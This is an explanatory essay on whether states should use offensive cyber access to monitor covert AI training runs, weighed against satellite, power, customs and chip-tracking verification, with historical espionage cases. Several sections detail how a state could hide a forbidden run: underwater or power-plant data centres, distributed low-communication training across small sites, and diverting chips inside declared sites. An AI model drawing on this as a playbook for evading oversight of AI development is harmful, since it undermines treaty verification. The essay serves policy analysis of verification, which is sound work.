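# Should states use offensive cyber access to monitor covert AI training runs?

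## What does it mean to watch AI training through hacked systems?

Cyber access is a state's unauthorised ability to read or control someone else's computer system. Intelligence agencies have long used it against foreign ministries, armies and companies. Some strategists propose also using it against developers of artificial intelligence (AI), to learn whether a rival is secretly training a powerful model and perhaps to stop the training. Unlike using satellites or informants, breaking into a system often requires flaws that the software's makers do not know about, and everyone else who runs the software stays exposed while the agency keeps those flaws secret.

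### Training runs, open and covert

A training run is the computation that fits an AI model to data. The model starts as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with more or less random values. The computer processes a piece of data, measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. For the largest models, this takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. The finished weights are the model, so anyone who copies them has the model without paying for the run.

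Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) estimate that the most powerful systems of that year were trained with roughly 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. They concede that no single measure is perfect, but a FLOP limit is fairly simple to write down, and many proposals for international agreements include one.

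A training run is covert when the people behind it hide it from other states, whether or not an agreement forbids it. They might put the chips in an undeclared data centre, or in hidden rooms within a declared one, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes. They might spread the work over many small sites, the tactic that *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines. Or they might use a large, well-known data centre and misreport what its chips are doing. Wasil and colleagues treat such misreporting as a separate problem from finding secret buildings, and looking inside the computers has the most obvious appeal in this case.

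Secrecy about AI training is weak evidence of wrongdoing. A company that keeps its next model secret for commercial reasons also hides it from foreign governments, so much ordinary AI development is covert by this definition.

### Why another state would want to know

One reason to watch training runs through hacked systems is to check whether another government is complying with an agreement to cap or license them. So far, such agreements exist only as drafts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies partly on national technical means for verification. These are a state's own methods of checking on another state without its cooperation, and the draft includes signals collection among them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that intelligence agencies could look for forbidden research projects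 much as they once looked for covert weapons programmes. It cites as precedent the official British review of 2004 on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction. That review recorded successes, such as the exposure of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network, as well as the failure over Iraq, where the agencies had described weapons that did not exist.

The other reasons do not depend on an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state with sole possession of a far superior AI could gain a "strategic monopoly" on power, including the means to neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons. They add that a state racing to build such an AI might lose control of it, which would also endanger its neighbours. On their account, rivals have reason to be alarmed whether the project succeeds or fails.

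Each of these worries requires different information. To show that someone has broken a FLOP limit, an agency needs to know the size of the run. To judge a bid for military advantage, it needs to know what the model can do and who will be able to use it. The danger of losing control of the model depends on how the developers test and contain it, which an agency can't learn by counting chips.

### The Slack and iPhone sentence

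In their case for hacking, Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state could spy on the AI work of most companies with nothing more than "a Slack or iPhone zero-day software exploit." Slack is a workplace chat service, and a zero-day is a flaw that the product's maker does not yet know about. Their reasoning is that an AI company's secrets pass through its employees' messages and phones, so a spy does not need to get into the data centre.

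The claim is plausible, but it is a single sentence with no supporting case or test. The phrase "an iPhone zero-day" also understates the work involved. According to the news digest Briefly, Google's security analysts reviewed the zero-days that attackers had used in 2025 and noted that attacks on phones often chained three or more flaws to achieve a single goal. Slack is a better example for American companies than for Chinese ones, because ByteDance and Alibaba, which both train large models, make their own workplace chat software. The claim also overstates what is needed in one respect, since a stolen password can open an employee's account without a software flaw.

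It appears in a call for states to expand their arsenal of cyberattacks on AI projects, and the next sentence is about poisoning data and corrupting model weights. The passage supports the paper's larger proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

Writers on treaty verification give hacking a much smaller role. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals for policing an AI agreement. Six list satellite surveillance as a way to find hidden computing capacity, while only two list cyber intelligence or signals intelligence (the interception of communications and other transmissions). None of the ten methods that Wasil and colleagues describe consists of breaking into a developer's systems, though they mention that a state might obtain electricity-grid data by espionage. *International Security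 Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which is mainly about chips designed to enforce rules themselves, expects intelligence agencies to try to "penetrate" foreign agencies and militaries to look for cheating, a term that covers planting agents as well as hacking.

### From a flaw to a source of intelligence

Suppose that a researcher at an intelligence agency finds a vulnerability in a popular messaging app, a flaw in software or hardware that someone can use to break in. Before the agency can use it, engineers have to build an exploit, a tool that uses one or more vulnerabilities, and make it run reliably on the versions of the app that the target's staff have installed. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study of real zero-days and their exploits for the research institute RAND, found that this step took a median of 22 days. AI has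 very likely shortened it since. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named two American models in 2026 as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" that speeds up the discovery of flaws and the writing of malicious software.

An agency without such engineers can buy the tool. Firms such as NSO Group and Intellexa sell spyware that relies on zero-days, and their customers include government agencies and intelligence services, according to *Google: Commercial Surveillance Vendors Dominated Zero-Day Exploitation in 2025* (Decipher, 2026).

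Operators then use the exploit against a particular phone or account. If it works, they try to keep their access without being noticed. They copy messages, documents or calendars, and analysts search these for the few items that bear on a training run. Collection and analysis can last for days or years and take up most of the labour of espionage. After reading a developer's chat for six months, analysts may still disagree about what a project's code name refers to.

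At some point the access ends. The maker may find the flaw independently and issue a patch, a software update that closes it. The target's security staff or an outside firm may catch the exploit in use and report it, or an employee may buy a new phone. Discovery is common enough that Google's analysts publish an annual count. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers were caught using in 2025, against 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The number that went undetected is unknown. Catching an exploit does not always reveal who used it. Google could attribute only 42 of the 90, and it linked 18 of those to commercial spyware vendors, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*.

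A patch protects only those who install it. So a flaw can be public knowledge, with a fix available, and still let an intruder into every machine whose owner has not updated. A zero-day, by contrast, is a vulnerability unknown to the maker of the product, for which no fix exists. (Google and RAND draw the line slightly elsewhere. They go by whether a public patch existed, which lets in flaws that the maker knew about and had not yet fixed.)

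The kind of flaw an agency needs depends on the target. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, does not suffer much from "patch lag", while power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure may run unpatched for years or even decades. Phones are also updated often, so spying on an AI company's staff through up-to-date phones probably takes zero-days. A data centre's power supply may be open to attack through publicly known flaws. The distinction matters for policy because the charge that a government leaves the public exposed by keeping flaws secret applies only to zero-days, not to flaws the maker has already announced.

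### Keeping, watching and disrupting

A government can decide separately whether to keep exploits, whether to spy with them, and whether to use them to disrupt a rival's work. Arguments about hacking AI developers often treat these as one decision, though the harms from each fall on different people.

To keep an exploit, an agency has to keep the vulnerability secret for later use (retention) instead of telling the maker, which could then fix it (disclosure). Ablon, in slides for a talk also called *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, lists the interests that a government has to weigh: defence, intelligence and law enforcement, commerce, and relations with international partners. The US government makes this choice through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Retention exposes every user of the product, including those in the agency's own country, from the first day, even if the agency never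 uses the exploit.

Watching AI training through hacked systems puts the state's relations with its target at risk, because the target may discover the intrusion and respond. An agency can watch without keeping any software flaws secret, since it can get in through a flaw that is already known or a stolen password. If it rents a tool from a spyware vendor, the vendor keeps the flaw secret instead, which leaves the public no safer than if the agency had done so.

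Disruption means changing or breaking something, for example by corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often. Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish it from espionage, which their example of an escalation ladder puts on the lowest rung, below what they call the covert sabotage threshold. They place the theft of model weights above that threshold, next to degrading training runs, although copying weights breaks nothing. They don't explain why, but the placement makes sense because a state that copies a rival's weights gains a powerful model instead of just learning that one exists.

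A government can therefore stockpile exploits and use them to read a rival's messages while ruling out sabotage, much as it can photograph a missile base without bombing it. But it might not keep to that policy. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites Operation Outside the Box as a case in which intelligence agencies helped international inspectors find undeclared nuclear sites. That operation was Israel's 2007 air strike on a reactor in Syria, and the inspectors came only after the bombing. The software does not limit a government to watching, so the policy depends on what leaders do when they get bad news.

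### What the public record contains

There is little public evidence that states hack AI developers to monitor their training runs. Such operations would be secret, so the lack of evidence is a poor guide to how often they happen. Most of the publicly known cases involve spying on American companies, but without hacking or for purposes other than monitoring training runs.

In October 2026, US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a company conference room (Associated Press, 2026, *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room*). The allegation is against an insider and does not involve hacking. The same month, the security firm Proofpoint described a China-aligned group that had posed as an Anthropic employee and as a former White House official. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026)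 reports that the group sought the logins of AI policy experts, who do not train models. In September, three US agencies had accused Chinese AI companies of distillation, which copies a model's capabilities without a break-in by collecting its answers and training another model on them (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

The companies take the threat seriously. Anthropic told investors that people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted it and would continue to, and OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Former officials told Congress in July that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). These concerns are all about theft, but a government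 that only wanted to know whether a large training run was under way would leave fewer traces than one that stole the results.

China has made even fewer such accusations against the United States. Beijing says that the US National Security Agency attacked China's National Time Service Center and prepared the means to disrupt it. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, repeats the charge. The centre keeps the country's standard time and does not train AI. Chen named the two American models as a danger but did not allege that anyone had used them against China.

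The best public support for the Slack and iPhone sentence is indirect. On 5 December 2026, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, relayed two newspaper reports. The Financial Times put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale of security for AI developers. Only the top two levels are meant to withstand the hackers of leading states. The New York Times cited US officials who suspect that hackers tied to China breached sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. Reuters could not confirm either report. If both are right, an AI company's chat channels are probably no harder to breach than those government networks.

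## What can outsiders detect without hacking?

The case for hacking depends on what states can find out by other means. If satellites already show how large a rival's new data centre is, a government gains little by hacking to learn the same thing. Wasil and colleagues describe five national technical means: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Their other five methods, which involve inspections and self-reporting chips, need someone's consent. They also suggest how a determined government might evade each method.

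### Buildings, heat and electricity

Outsiders can identify a large data centre from satellite images of its cooling equipment. AI chips turn almost all the electricity they draw into heat, and the equipment that removes it is usually on the roof or beside the building.

*How to Catch a GPU* calculates the size below which this clue disappears. A site with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers. The building can be as small as 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building stands out. At 1,000 chips, the operator can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container.

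The evidence for a 10 MW detection limit is limited. It comes mostly from one open-source classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. An intelligence agency with better images may well be able to detect smaller ones.

Wasil and colleagues are more optimistic about infrared images, because heat is hard to mask, but they note that a state could build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examine the second option in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, using the example of 100,000 H100s on the seabed. They calculate that a current of about 0.17 metres per second would dilute 200 MW of heat enough to keep surface warming to 0.3 °C or less, which is within natural variation. In a calm lake, the surface would warm by at least 0.7 °C, and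 by about 2.4 °C in summer. The satellites are also poorly suited to detecting this warming. Landsat-8's thermal images have a resolution of only 100 metres. HotSat-2's are much sharper, but analysts cannot derive absolute sea temperatures from the band it uses.

The scheme has other weaknesses. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cable, and analysts can track them. Large training runs also need constant repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Teague and colleagues conclude that a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building would make a better hiding place, since technicians could walk in and lorries could deliver the equipment without attracting notice.

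Electricity is harder to do without, and analysts who know how much of it reaches a site can estimate roughly how much computing the site does. They may not need grid data to find candidate sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that public satellite images show the transmission lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use about as much power as large data centres. It also says that it is unlikely that any large data centre currently runs on buried lines.

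However, a state could put the chips inside a smelter, and the draft agreement contemplates sending inspectors to all smelters. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state might put a data centre inside a power plant. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, mention naval reactors. The United States has at least 100 of these, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. A few could supply a very large training run without a grid connection.

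### Shipments, payments and people

Customs records can reveal a site before anyone switches it on. If a region imports far more AI chips than its declared data centres need, the surplus has gone somewhere else. A government can avoid this trace by making chips at home or by using older ones, but few countries can make their own. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips require, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

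*Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' public statements and private paperwork could expose a hidden site.

Banks could flag unusually large payments for AI hardware, and investigators could compare them with the customs data. Wasil and colleagues cite a precedent in which a bank's report of a suspicious transaction led American investigators to an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million. Buyers could use shell companies to avoid detection, and a state that controls its own banks can hide domestic payments from foreign investigators entirely.

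Of the five sources, only whistleblowers are likely to explain what a run is for. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, under which three people shared $83 million for revealing that the investment bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The analogy is weak for a secret state project, where an engineer might face prison and would have to get a message past people whose job is to stop it. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a state could block such contact, and propose regular face-to-face interviews with staff, but these would require the state's cooperation.

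### How much power a forbidden run needs

A training run might use 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP over 100 days. That is about as much compute as the run behind xAI's Grok 4, the largest known when the research institute Epoch AI used it for comparison in *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*

A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the chips together must perform 5.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> useful operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. At 40% utilisation, a chip with a nominal speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, roughly that of an H100, contributes 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>, so the run would need about 145,000 of them.

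The run draws about 200 MW, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and other equipment. Published figures for the H100 fall on either side of that assumption. Scher and Thiergart put 5,000 chips at 6 MW, or 1.2 kilowatts each, and Teague and colleagues put 100,000 at 150 MW, or 1.5 kilowatts each. With those figures, the total would be between about 175 and 220 MW.

A single site of this size is some twenty times larger than the smallest that satellites find reliably. The picture changes with newer chips or a different legal limit:

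| Run, completed in 100 days at 40% utilisation | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, H100-class chips | 145,000 | 200 MW |
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, Nvidia GB200 chips | 27,000 to 54,000 | 72 to 145 MW |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, H100-class chips | 290,000 | 400 MW |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, H100-class chips | 290 | 0.4 MW |

The lower figures for the GB200 follow from Epoch AI's estimate that 10,000 MW would run about 3.7 million of these chips, with a combined speed of 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP per second. Manufacturers quote higher speeds for less precise arithmetic. The higher figures apply if the developers want more precision and get half the speed.

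*How to Catch a GPU* compares draft agreements, and the last two rows show the range of their outright bans on training. The strictest would forbid runs on hardware that fits into three shipping containers. Satellites will not find runs that small, so the power calculation is reassuring only if an agreement sets a high limit.

Even a high limit becomes less useful with time. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that each year, better training methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third, and new chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt. If both trends held for two years, developers could match the capability of the 200 MW run with about 9 MW. To keep catching violations, a state would have to lower the FLOP limit and then look for smaller sites.

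### Twenty sites instead of one

The state could also divide the 200 MW run among twenty 10 MW sites, each with about 7,200 chips. Each site would be at the edge of what the open-source classifier could recognise, and many other data centres are at least as large. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Dividing the run among forty 5 MW sites would make it even harder to detect.

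Whether this works depends on how well chips in different places can train one model. In ordinary training, chips exchange their proposed adjustments to the model after every step, which requires enormous bandwidth. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) reduces this traffic. Each site trains a full copy of the model on its own share of the data for many steps, up to 500 in the original research, and then sends out the changes in its weights. The system averages these changes, uses the average to update a shared model, and sends the updated model back to the sites.

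The method has improved quickly. In early 2025, Clark described in *Import AI 398* a Google DeepMind variant that sends the weights in portions while training continues. It needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training and produced similar results. Clark observed that much AI policy assumes governments can control development by watching large data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways this assumption can fail. A large company can link its own distant clusters, or a community can pool computers over the internet.

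Splitting training across distant data centres is the more relevant option for a state with a secret programme, and it now works at a modest scale. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions. The links carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can handle. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, those trained this way averaged 64.1% across a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% for those trained conventionally.

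In this newer version the sites no longer wait for each other. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) explains that a central program merges the updates once a minimum number of sites have reported, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. This is meant to keep training going when hardware fails. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, sixteen independent groups spent 86% of the available computing time on useful work, compared with 40% for a single group that shrank and regrew as chips failed and recovered. A government could use the same design to switch off one site during an inspection and continue training at the other nineteen. It could also mix whatever chips it had obtained, since Douillard found that chips of different generations and speeds could train a model together without loss of quality.

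Training over the internet has made progress too. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights that volunteers trained on scattered machines, joining and leaving as they liked. The model is broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size. But in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that the largest such runs used about a thousandth of the computation behind the leading models. Although these runs were growing about twentyfold a year, Epoch AI expected them not to catch up this decade.

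That forecast is little reassurance about states. Epoch AI thinks the bandwidth problem can be solved. It expects internet projects to fall short because they cannot gather enough chips, but a government that already owns 145,000 chips does not need to gather any.

Spreading a run over many sites would still make it less efficient. Scher and Thiergart assume a 30% penalty for twenty sites, which they consider well within a state's budget, but the penalty could be higher. Epoch AI reads earlier research on DiLoCo as showing that moving from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computation. On the same trend, a run over twenty sites would need about 1.8 times as much computation, so the 100-day run would take 180 days. A state could avoid most of this loss by laying its own fibre. Epoch AI calculated that a 10,000 MW run over 23 sites, connected by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated cable,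 would take at most 5% longer than on one site. The network would add less than 1% to construction costs, but a rival might notice the digging.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that distributed training will work with minimal losses, and conclude that verification has to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Their assumption is the safer one for a treaty meant to last more than a couple of years.

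### What a public map can show

Epoch AI also maps large AI data centres using public information, and a well-equipped intelligence agency could do at least as much. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes the method. The researchers look for sites in news reports, permits and satellite images, then count and measure the cooling fans. They use these figures to estimate the cooling capacity, then the power, and then the amount of computing. The actual cooling capacity can be half or twice the estimate, depending on how fast the fans run.

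The results can be quite detailed. Epoch AI estimated, partly from gas turbine permits, that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio drew 691 MW of power. It also concluded, partly from Elon Musk's posts, that xAI had 110,000 GB200 chips running at Colossus 2 in Memphis. A government hiding a training run would not publish permits, and its officials would not post about the chips, so the method would lose much of its supporting evidence.

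At its launch the map covered 13 of the largest American sites, and by November 2025 Epoch AI estimated that it covered 15% of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide. The other 85% was not necessarily hidden, because the researchers had started with the biggest and most visible sites, mostly in one country. They have since looked at sites elsewhere. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page lists a November 2026 report on a Huawei site at Horinger in China.

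Some gaps will remain however many sites the researchers add. They warn that many data centres below 100 MW could escape notice and together hold a significant share of computing power. All twenty sites in the example would be below that size. The researchers also write that even with a perfect analysis of a building, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it".

### Counting chips instead of buildings

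Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than buildings, because buildings are easy to disguise. Fewer than twenty factories make advanced chips, and tracking them would keep inspectors from wasting time on ordinary data centres, which accounted for more than 80% of the industry's power use when Scher and Thiergart wrote.

Detection is difficult because so many chips have already left the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* uses Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. Another 1.1 million are attributed to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. According to the paper, investigators could probably trace most of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. That is about seven times the 145,000 needed for the example run. The missing chips are probably spread among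 many owners, but nobody can rule out from public records that a state has collected enough of them for such a run.

Smuggling would add to that stock. The example run needs less than 1% of the world's AI chips, and a smuggler can move them in small consignments through buyers who look legitimate, so the exporting country's customs data would show a series of lawful sales. Watching for a sudden surge in imports is useful for detecting a government that buys quickly, but much less useful for detecting one that spreads its purchases over two years and several neighbouring countries.

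Renting chips leaves even less to find. A developer can pay for time on chips in another country and use them over a network. The chips stay with their registered owner at their registered location, and no goods cross a border for customs to inspect. Commercial rentals are already hard to follow. AI companies rent computing from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and 404 Media notes that the terms for a particular data centre are sometimes secret. The provider knows who the customer is, or at least who pays the bill. But only two of the eight sets of proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* would make computing providers check their customers' identities, and only one would restrict access to cloud computing for countries outside the agreement.

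### Forbidden work at a known site

Outsiders are most likely to catch a state that builds a large new data centre in breach of an agreement, and least likely to catch one that does forbidden work in a known data centre.

Suppose a company has declared a 1,000 MW site, which it uses to answer customers' questions and train permitted models. If it moves a fifth of the site's chips to a forbidden run, it needs no new chips, buildings, cooling plants or power lines, and it makes no suspicious payments. The site's electricity use need not change either, because the chips were already busy.

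Closer study of the power supply would probably not establish what kind of AI work is under way. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power consumption alone can distinguish one kind from another when the operator is trying to deceive, unless inspectors also get temporary access to the code. Wasil and colleagues expect rough energy measurements to expose only large violations. Harack and colleagues write that unilateral methods in general, including intelligence operations, can show the "broad shape" of a state's activities, such as its investment in computing and power, but do not reliably reveal its computations in detail.

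A site's total power sets an upper limit on how much training it can do. With H100-class chips, the 1,000 MW site could complete at most five runs of the example's size every hundred days. Without information from someone inside, an analyst observing the cooling towers could not tell whether the site had completed five such runs or none.

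## What would hacked access add, and how far could it be trusted?

The case for hacking is clearest for the job records kept by a large AI site's scheduling software, which show who started each job, how many chips it used and for how long. An analyst with a copy could quickly find out whether the 1,000 MW site had completed five forbidden runs or none.

A developer's other files could provide information that satellites can't. Test results show what a model can do, and safety reviews show how well its developers think they can contain it. Research notes describe the training methods, which determine how much capability the developers get from a given amount of computation. Budgets and plans could reveal next year's projects before construction starts. An agency might also learn from staff messages who ordered a run and whether the army expects to use the model.

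Hacking also needs no consent. An inspector sees the rooms and records the host has agreed to open, while a hacker can read what officials write to each other when they think no outsider is reading.

Perhaps the best argument for hacked access is that good intelligence prevents attacks on innocent projects. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead. Washington activates its sabotage plans, but China was only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Arnold tells the story to show the danger of acting on poor information, but hacking might have prevented the mistake by obtaining a few authentic planning documents that showed what the chips were for.

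### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic recently let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, see much of what a very successful spy would want. METR was studying how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the results, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI.

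METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for most of it, perhaps 80%. A rival that watched only Anthropic's buildings, chips and power supply would have had little chance of noticing the acceleration.

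In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, they saw but could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could accelerate other developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likewise cites information about computing and training as an example of what the company shows evaluators but keeps from the public. The files most useful for monitoring a rival are therefore also among the most useful for catching up with it.

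The same assessment suggests that access to files may leave questions unsettled. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to read it. These specialists could ask the people who had made a chart what it meant, while a foreign analyst would have only the chart and some messages about it.

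An Anthropic report illustrates what hacked access might reveal about whether a developer had crossed a legal limit. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A spy who stole the private version would have learned that the company was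 closer to the threshold than it had told the public, but not whether it had crossed it.

### The Syrian official's computer

The best-known case in which stolen computer files exposed a secret programme is Al Kibar, the Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in September 2007. *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012), a New Yorker article based on interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials, reports that agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, entered the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, while he was out in early March 2007. In less than an hour, they copied secret files from his computer, including roughly three dozen colour photographs taken inside a building in the Syrian desert.

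Other accounts disagree about almost every detail. The New Republic's *Uncovering Syria's Secret Nuclear Site* repeats a report by the German magazine Der Spiegel that the theft took place at a London hotel in late 2006 and yielded construction plans, letters and hundreds of photographs. Ynetnews' *The long road to Syria*, drawing on a book, reports that two men installed spyware on a Syrian official's laptop, also in a London hotel, but at the end of July 2007. If Makovsky is right that Israel showed the photographs to American leaders that spring, they cannot have come from a break-in in July.

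There is also no official confirmation of the computer theft. Israel acknowledged the air strike in 2018, but Code and Dagger's *4 Highlights from Israel's Secret Operation in Syria* notes that officials apparently would not confirm the theft, so the newspaper Haaretz quoted The New Yorker's version instead. In Arms Control Wonk's podcast *The Strike on Al Kibar* (2018), the nuclear weapons scholar Jeffrey Lewis took the Haaretz article as confirmation of the theft. If Code and Dagger is right, Haaretz was repeating The New Yorker's 2012 story. CCDCOE's *Operation Orchard/Outside the Box (2007)*, a case summary from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, qualifies its account of the theft with "reportedly".

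The photographs themselves are better documented. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* describes a CIA video, shown to members of Congress in April 2008, that included pictures from inside the building. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, and President Bashar al-Assad called it "a military site under construction".

Without these pictures the case was weak. American eavesdroppers noticed frequent phone calls between a place called Al Kibar and North Korea in 2004, according to the Spiegel account, but Israel failed for years to notice the reactor. Harel and Benn report in *No Longer a Secret* that some senior intelligence figures consider this the country's worst intelligence failure since the 1973 war. Syria had disguised the site by leaving out the fences and anti-aircraft guns that analysts look for, and by making the building resemble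 a Byzantine fortress like the ruin across the river. Lewis doubted that it was a reactor when only satellite images were public, but changed his mind when he saw pictures of the interior, which had many features of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, a model that only the North Koreans had built in 35 years.

The Americans checked the photographs in several ways. According to Makovsky, the CIA compared them with satellite images, and government imagery analysts, nuclear experts at the Department of Energy and an outside specialist also examined them. A CIA team assigned to challenge the finding concluded, "If it's not a nuclear reactor, then it's a fake nuclear reactor."

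Knowing that the building was a reactor did not settle what Syria meant to do with it. The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President George W. Bush that it was part of a weapons programme. But his analysts could not find the other parts, such as a plant to extract plutonium or work on a warhead, so they gave that conclusion "low confidence". Bush decided he could not justify an attack on that basis, while Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, ordered an air strike based on the same facts. After the strike, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) said there was "good reason to believe" the reactor was not for peaceful purposes.

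As a precedent for monitoring AI, the case supports the claim that one careless official's laptop can reveal what years of surveillance missed. It offers less support for stockpiling software flaws, because in Makovsky's version the agents physically entered the house, and none of the other versions mentions a zero-day. An AI project would also be harder to recognise from stolen pictures. A plutonium reactor has distinctive parts, while the code and test charts of a forbidden training run may look like those of a permitted one. The two differ in the size of the run and the purpose of the model, and purpose remained in dispute in the 2007 case.

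### A Dutch service inside a Russian hacking group

A Dutch case comes closer to long-term monitoring. In January 2018 the newspaper de Volkskrant and the television programme Nieuwsuur reported that hackers from the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, broke into the network of Cozy Bear in 2014. Western governments link this hacking group to Russian intelligence. By this account, the Dutch also took control of a security camera in the corridor outside the group's office, compared visitors' faces with those of known spies, and warned the Americans about an attack on the State Department.

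The sources were anonymous American and Dutch officials, and the Dutch government would not confirm the story at the time. If it is accurate, a small country's intelligence service watched a secretive Russian unit at work for at least a year and identified its members, which it could not have done by satellite. However, the unit had to be online to break into foreign computers, while developers of a secret AI model can do much of their work offline.

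### Arnold's four problems

Arnold's essay raises four problems for any state that tries to follow a rival's progress. Chips, computing power and data centres may be poor guides to that progress. It may come in spurts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. The work may be spread over many laboratories and sites. Espionage can also raise tensions, partly because a state that spies to monitor a rival can use what it learns to speed up its own work.

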